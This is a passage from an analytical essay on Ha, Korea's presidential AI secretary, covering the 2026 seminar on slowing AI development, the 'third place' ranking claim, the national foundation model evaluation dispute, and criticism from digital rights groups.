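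He wanted the state to withdraw eventually. Under a programme called "AI for All", people would use Korean AI assistants, and data from that use would improve the models. Better models would attract more users, some of whom would pay, and the state could then phase out public funding, as 안 reported. The plan is weakest at the first step, because people may choose a better foreign assistant and never produce the data.

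### The seminar on slowing AI development

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower development of the most capable models so that safety measures could catch up. It set off an argument in Silicon Valley and Washington. 전자신문's *[ET시론]AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026), a column in a Korean technology newspaper, presented the argument as company heads themselves asking for a slowdown. 안 reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with the direction.

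The Korean government answered within days. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, wrote on social media on 16 September that Korea had no room to slow down. He said slowing down was different for a country in the lead than for one still catching up. He instead proposed "speed responsibility" (속도책임), which meant pressing the accelerator on research and industrial use while fitting brakes that work.

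The council adopted Bae's phrase at its 1 October seminar on the question. About 70 people attended, including council members and officials from ministries and the national AI Safety Institute. In a video message, Ha said what mattered was which strategy Korea chose and carried out, and which capabilities it needed. He accepted that the risks grow as the technology advances, and that Korea must build safeguards and evaluation methods alongside the models. He was cautious about slowing Korean development for that reason. He wanted Korea to have its own voice on safety and rules, and 김 reported him saying that for this "we have to be able to build well" and have the power to influence others.

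In a separate statement, Ha called safe frontier AI a necessity and promised that the council would help ministries balance catching up quickly with early security measures. In blunter headlines, 전자신문 reported that the council had declared there would be no slowdown, and iNews24 put slowing down second to building capability. Ha did not rule out a slowdown in the sentences that reporters quoted. He also spoke of building safety and capability together, and no longer ranked the lack of competitiveness above every other threat, as he had on his 2024 slide.

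Nobody in the press accounts of the seminar wanted Korea to slow its research. Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, came closest to arguing for a slowdown. Choi said Korean rules classify AI systems by their use or by the computation used to train them, and that neither criterion is enough for general-purpose models whose abilities are hard to predict. If Choi is right, Korea is developing models faster than it can regulate them, which is Amodei's complaint on a smaller scale.

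Outside the seminar, some people in Korean AI were more worried. Shin Jeong-gyu, who runs Lablup, said that people who build AI were now sure it was dangerous, and that a big accident would eventually happen despite every precaution. He hoped it would not be fatal. Even so, he thought nobody would slow down. Yoo Chang-dong of KAIST thought it unrealistic to hold back research inside companies, but wanted them to pace product releases and test products first. Park Ji-hwan, another company head, pointed out that engineers build cars that can do 200 km/h, but the law limits drivers to 100. All three spoke to 김 (2026), in *[AI 속도 논쟁③] "200㎞ 달려도 도로에선 100㎞"…한국 AI, 어디서 브레이크 걸까*.

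Ha has a good answer to the idea that Korea should slow down alone. The models that worry Amodei come from American and Chinese companies, and a pause in Korea would not delay them. But Amodei's proposal was mainly about the leaders. Korea could support an agreement among them while it keeps catching up, and Ha's reported remarks leave open whether it should. They also leave open when Korea itself would slow down. His reason for not slowing down is that Korea is behind, which will no longer be true if his policy succeeds, and he named no level of ability or danger at which he would want to slow down.

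The claim that influence depends on being able to build AI is only partly convincing. In 2024 Ha accepted that the EU's AI Act would be a benchmark for other countries, although Europe was behind in building large models. Korea also supplies memory chips that the leading developers need. Ha has described this as strong leverage, and he could have suggested using it for safety as well as trade.

Ha's argument about evaluation is stronger, because people who have trained a large model know better where to look for problems in someone else's. Lee Han-wool of the security company AIM Intelligence told the seminar that Korea must be able to assess and control models independently while working with other countries. But this work requires staff, and according to a ZDNet Korea headline three days before the seminar, the country's safety evaluation staff numbered six. Hiring more would be a cheap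 way to get the voice Ha wants, and Korea could do it before it had a frontier model.

The seminar also showed how easily speed and responsibility can be separated in "speed responsibility". Kim Sung-hoon, chief executive of the model developer Upstage, said AI was moving towards systems that improve themselves. According to iNews24, he wanted Korea to obtain that technology first and consider safeguards and a slower pace afterwards. ZDNet Korea reported that he wanted to do both together. The difference matters because self-improvement is one of the abilities that advocates of slowing AI development fear most, and safeguards introduced afterwards may be too late.

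### The claim of third place

In his message to the seminar, Ha also said that a little over a year of the national foundation model project had raised Korea's frontier AI ability to about third in the world. In the August post he had put Korea in the "third-place range" (3위권) and said it could chase the United States and China, and on 2 September he had ranked it after those two in basic technology and foundation models. 전자신문 described the council's position more carefully, saying that Korea was competing with a group around third place.

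The claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the message. If third place does not yet give Korea a voice on safety rules, then only the top two have one, and ordinary catching up will not be enough. A country can also rank third and still be far behind. At his August press conference Ha spoke of narrowing the gap and joining the leading group, so he did not think Korea was in it yet.

On 20 October, just after Boston Consulting Group put Korea in the top group of its AI Maturity Matrix for 2026, Ha wrote on Facebook that the country's investments in its own models, computing and AI companies were winning international recognition and producing results. "Now the real contest begins", he added. He expected AI agents and robots to be a bigger opportunity for Korea because of its factories.

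BCG's assessment does not confirm third place. It puts South Korea in a top group of seven with the United States, China, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Japan, so South Korea could be anywhere from first to seventh. BCG also measured something different, namely how strongly AI could affect each of more than 75 economies and how ready each was to benefit, based on factors such as talent, investment, regulation and research. The top group includes Singapore but not France, even though France has Mistral, one of Europe's best-known model developers.

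Ha was right that BCG praised the policies he mentioned. According to ZDNet Korea, BCG singled out Korea's ability to develop its own models and its large public investment. But a government can rise in a ranking that counts public investment by spending, before anyone knows what the money has achieved. BCG had also added indicators that year for computing and home-grown models, the areas where Korea had spent, so part of the promotion may come from the new method.

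A fair test of third place would compare the best Korean model with the best French, Canadian, British and Japanese ones on the same tasks, and report the gap to the American and Chinese leaders. It would first require deciding whether Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American owner, counts as British. If it does, third place would be very hard for Korea to claim; otherwise the claim is plausible and consistent with the BCG result.

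Ha continued to give speeches through the autumn, including a congratulatory address at a business newspaper's AI forum in Seoul on 12 November, which 이데일리 (2026) photographed. He made his most self-critical remark on 26 October, at the launch of an AI initiative in the National Assembly. He said the success of the whole AI transition would depend on industries in the regions. 전자신문 reported that he said he had found enthusiasm there, but also a gap between the policies central government plans and what reaches people there.

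## Evidence of his effect on public debate

Ha lectured to businesspeople, legislators and civil servants, and the government later did much of what he had asked for, but it is harder to show that his speaking was the reason.

### Testimony from June 2025

The strongest claim for Ha's influence comes from an unnamed source in Asia Economy's profile of him, who called him the key figure in putting sovereign AI on the policy agenda. The same source hoped that policy would reflect the private sector's views more strongly with Ha in the presidential office, and so had a reason to praise him as he prepared to oversee 100 trillion won of AI investment. The profile also doesn't support the claim with an example of an official or legislator who changed position after hearing Ha.

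The president's chief of staff introduced Ha as a pioneering advocate of sovereign AI. The Chosun Ilbo's editorial *S. Korea finally takes first step toward AI data center* welcomed him as a private-sector expert in his forties who had "long championed" a Korean model. The newspaper is conservative and President Lee is a liberal, so its editors had no partisan reason to flatter his appointee. By mid-2025, people on both sides of Korean politics associated Ha with sovereign AI.

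That still doesn't show that he persuaded them of it. A government that had already decided to build a Korean model would naturally hire the model's best-known advocate. The editorial cites ChatGPT, American companies' spending, China's cheap DeepSeek models and Taiwan's partnership with Nvidia as the reasons Korea had to hurry, and presents Ha as the person to do the job.

### His demands and the government's policies

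In the week of the appointment, 비즈한국 compared Ha's earlier positions with Lee's election pledges. The comparison can go back further, to his slides of 2022 and his interviews of 2024:

| What Ha wanted | When he said so | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Korean hyperscale model, for "AI sovereignty" | November 2022 | National foundation model project | June 2025 |
| Direct public investment in AI | August 2024 | Plan for 100 trillion won of public and private money | By June 2025 |
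| State-owned chips that companies share | Before June 2025 | Pledge to secure 50,000 GPUs | 2025 election campaign |
| Two narrow AI bills before a general law | July 2024 | A single AI Basic Act | December 2024 |
| A separate AI ministry | By June 2025 | A presidential secretary and a council, but no ministry | June and September 2025 |

Ha got the model, the money and the chips he wanted, but many other people wanted them too. 비즈한국 called direct state support for AI infrastructure a long-standing industry request and pointed to similar programmes abroad. Ha did not get the ministry or the order of legislation he wanted.

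The timing also weakens the claim that Ha set the agenda. The foundation model project began in the month he took office, so officials must have planned at least part of it before he could give them instructions. The previous government had already tried to build a national AI data centre. According to the Chosun Ilbo, it twice failed to find an operator, mainly because the state wanted a 51% stake and the power to decide while companies took full responsibility for operations and profits. Ha could have influenced these plans from the committees he sat on, but nobody has published evidence that he did.

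Ha has a good claim to have been early. His November 2022 slides came out shortly before ChatGPT, and more than a year before Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a summit in Dubai, in February 2024, that every country should own the production of its own intelligence. But few politicians cared about language models in November 2022, and Ha gained his large audience because of ChatGPT. His campaign before he joined the government also can't be separated from Naver's, since he was often speaking for both.

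Korea would probably have funded domestic AI without Ha, as other countries did. He more likely affected how it did so. When people worried that a few companies would hoard expensive GPUs, he argued that state ownership could guarantee fair distribution. The government then bought GPUs and supplied them to start-ups and universities. 김 reported that Ha explained in October 2026 that the state had addressed computing power first because companies and laboratories had too little to train models. Ha's specific argument came before a specific policy, and he had the office to carry it out. This is the best example of his influence, though it shows more influence on administration than on public opinion.

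No Korean survey or media study appears to measure whether Ha changed anyone's mind. A researcher could use BIGKinds, the Korea Press Foundation's news archive, to count how often newspapers used "sovereign AI" each month and see whether the number rose after his talks or after the news from OpenAI and Nvidia. That would measure journalists' vocabulary, but to measure public opinion, a pollster would have had to ask the same question before 2023 and again later.

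### The national foundation model project

Since 2025 Koreans have argued less about whether to build domestic models than about how. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the government chose five teams and aimed for at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models. By early 2026 it had eliminated two of them, NC AI and Naver Cloud, Ha's former employer. Ha was still the president's AI secretary. Naver's early elimination counts against any suspicion that the project existed to help the company, but Ha's role in the decision, if any, is unknown.

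Motif Technologies, a start-up, joined late, bringing the number of teams to four. In August 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis scored the teams' models on an index that combines nine tests. Motif came first with 47 points, followed by Upstage with 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG AI Research with 31, iNews24 reported. LG had earned the highest benchmark score in the first round, so the ranking depended heavily on the choice of test.

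On 18 August the science ministry eliminated Motif. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung acknowledged its strong benchmark scores but said it had done worse than the others on usability, according to 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*. Motif could lose despite those scores because benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' opinions for 35 and users' for 25. The Artificial Analysis index made up only 25 of the 40 benchmark points. If the ministry converted the index proportionally, Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage was worth 2.5 points in the final score.

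Motif objected. In *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것* (2026), 안광섭, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, argued that there would have been a dispute whichever team lost, because the government had failed to define what kind of project it was running. His diagnosis is fair, because a contest for the most capable model and a contest for the most useful one can have different winners.

Ha first replied on 31 August that the dispute was not about whether one company had done well or badly. He wanted to ask whether the format was still valid and to examine both technical excellence and the spread of the technology through industry, iNews24 reported. His reply left Ahn's question open because it gave no rule for a model that does well on one and badly on the other. A week later, Ha promised that experts from the council and the ministry would improve the evaluation methods and criteria.

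At an AI trade fair in Seoul on 6 October, Ha asked to take questions instead of giving the planned 30- to 40-minute lecture, because his lectures were already online. An engineer from a large Korean company asked how the national models could keep up with foreign ones. Ha answered that test scores were not enough and that developers had to choose the models in practice. He suggested counting how often developers worldwide pick Korean models to build AI agents and services, according to ZDNet Korea. He also wanted each large model to come with smaller, cheaper versions and a "harness", the tools that connect a model to an application. He called these personal suggestions, not government policy.

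Developers' choices are harder to manipulate than exam results, though they also reflect price and habit. Korea was starting from a low base on this kind of measure. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote in Herald Business in early 2026 that Chinese models had reached 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korea was not among the top ten countries developing strong open models in the same analysis.

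Others had publicly argued for putting real use ahead of benchmark scores before Ha's October remark, so he was not leading this part of the debate. On 10 August, 안 called for the evaluation to look at real use instead of benchmark scores. Nine days later, 김 reported that this view was spreading, and by then the ministry had already dropped its top scorer over usability. Ha may well have reached the same opinion independently, since 비즈한국 described him in 2025 as caring more about working services than about inventing every technology at home.

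It is also unclear whether Ha influenced the government's next step. On 31 August he raised the possibility of a new frontier model project, and on 2 October the ministry announced one. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in equity, which companies must match. About 83% of the state's money is for 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to figures in Nam (2026), *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. But Ha had said at his press conference that he expected the ministry was already working on plans. Ryu gave other reasons for the project, saying that the preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April had changed the competition and that the companies in the existing project had told the ministry that reaching the frontier would take a different approach.

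The older project continues with LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. Ryu expected two finalists by the end of 2026, but the ministry later gave the date as February 2027. The finalists can join the frontier project or adapt their models to particular industries. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubted that both projects were needed, saying companies and public bodies would use the better model. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wanted the government to define its goal first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Both spoke to Lee (2026), for *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

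The sharpest political criticism came from Han Dong-hoon, who had beaten Ha in Busan. Han wrote that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy." He was criticizing the government's review of the project, but some of the blame would fall on Ha, who was the president's AI secretary for most of the project's first year.

A test in October showed that the best foreign models can now understand Korean, which weakened one of Ha's oldest arguments. In 2022 he had argued, about GPT-3, that they could not. Researchers at Seoul National University asked domestic and foreign models 9,396 questions in Korean, and a foreign model came first in all seven areas. On understanding literary context, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 98.76% and the best Korean model 86.65% (서, 2026, *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*).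 The Korean models were older than those in the project's second round, so the result does not show how good the project's models are.

Support for a domestic model has outlasted that argument. Hickok questioned the spending on a large model and recommended small Korean ones, better energy efficiency and better testing. She also thought open models running on local machines mostly removed the security argument. But she agreed that Korea should "definitely" have an open Korean-language model. Ha answers people who would rely on foreign open models with his warning about unequal access to the best AI. Participants at a November roundtable complained that Korean strategy focused too narrowly on building models, but one of them, Lim Jong-in, still wanted domestic models for national security and cybersecurity, as Nam (2026) reported in *[ROUNDTABLE] Korea needs AI-ready ontology, should not end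 with developing models*. Ha had made the same complaint a month earlier, saying a good model alone would not put Korea in the top three.

### Citizens, workers and rights

Digital rights groups have a more basic objection, which is that the government treats AI as industrial policy. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's 2026 interview *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, Chang Yeo-kyeong, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights in Seoul, explains why she wants it to be social policy as well.

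Chang's example is care for the elderly. The national action plan proposes putting AI care robots in people's homes, which would delay the move to nursing facilities, save public money and help the robotics industry. She says the planners largely left out the question of whether the robots would improve care, because the welfare ministry had little say. She also says the science ministry excluded civil society when it led work on the AI Basic Act, and did not consult the National Human Rights Commission about the law's provisions on assessing AI's effects on basic rights. She counts very few representatives of citizens and workers on the National AI Strategy Council, and about 80% of its members were men.

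Chang does not name Ha, and he is not responsible for everything she discusses. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act before he entered government. But he was the council's executive secretary when it produced the action plan, and in August 2026 he called the plan the council's greatest achievement. Chang also says that the science ministry runs the council almost entirely. If she is right, Ha had less power over policy than his admirers suggest. Ha describes the council as a body that carries out policy and has influence over ministries' performance reviews and AI budgets.

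They also differ over speed. Chang complains that parliament rushed through a special act on data centres without consulting its environment committees. When asked on 31 August about the industry's most urgent obstacles, Ha named the permits for building data centres. The conditions he proposed two days later for supporting data centres would address some of nearby residents' concerns, but would not give them a say in whether to build.

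Some of Ha's remarks fit Chang's criticism. Kim reported that in October Ha named companies, start-ups and researchers as the people who carry out the national AI strategy. In August Ha proposed that writers and other copyright holders share in the income from AI. He also wanted to turn skilled factory workers' know-how into data before they retire, and promised support to the regional firms that employ them. He did not suggest in the published answer that the workers also share in the income.
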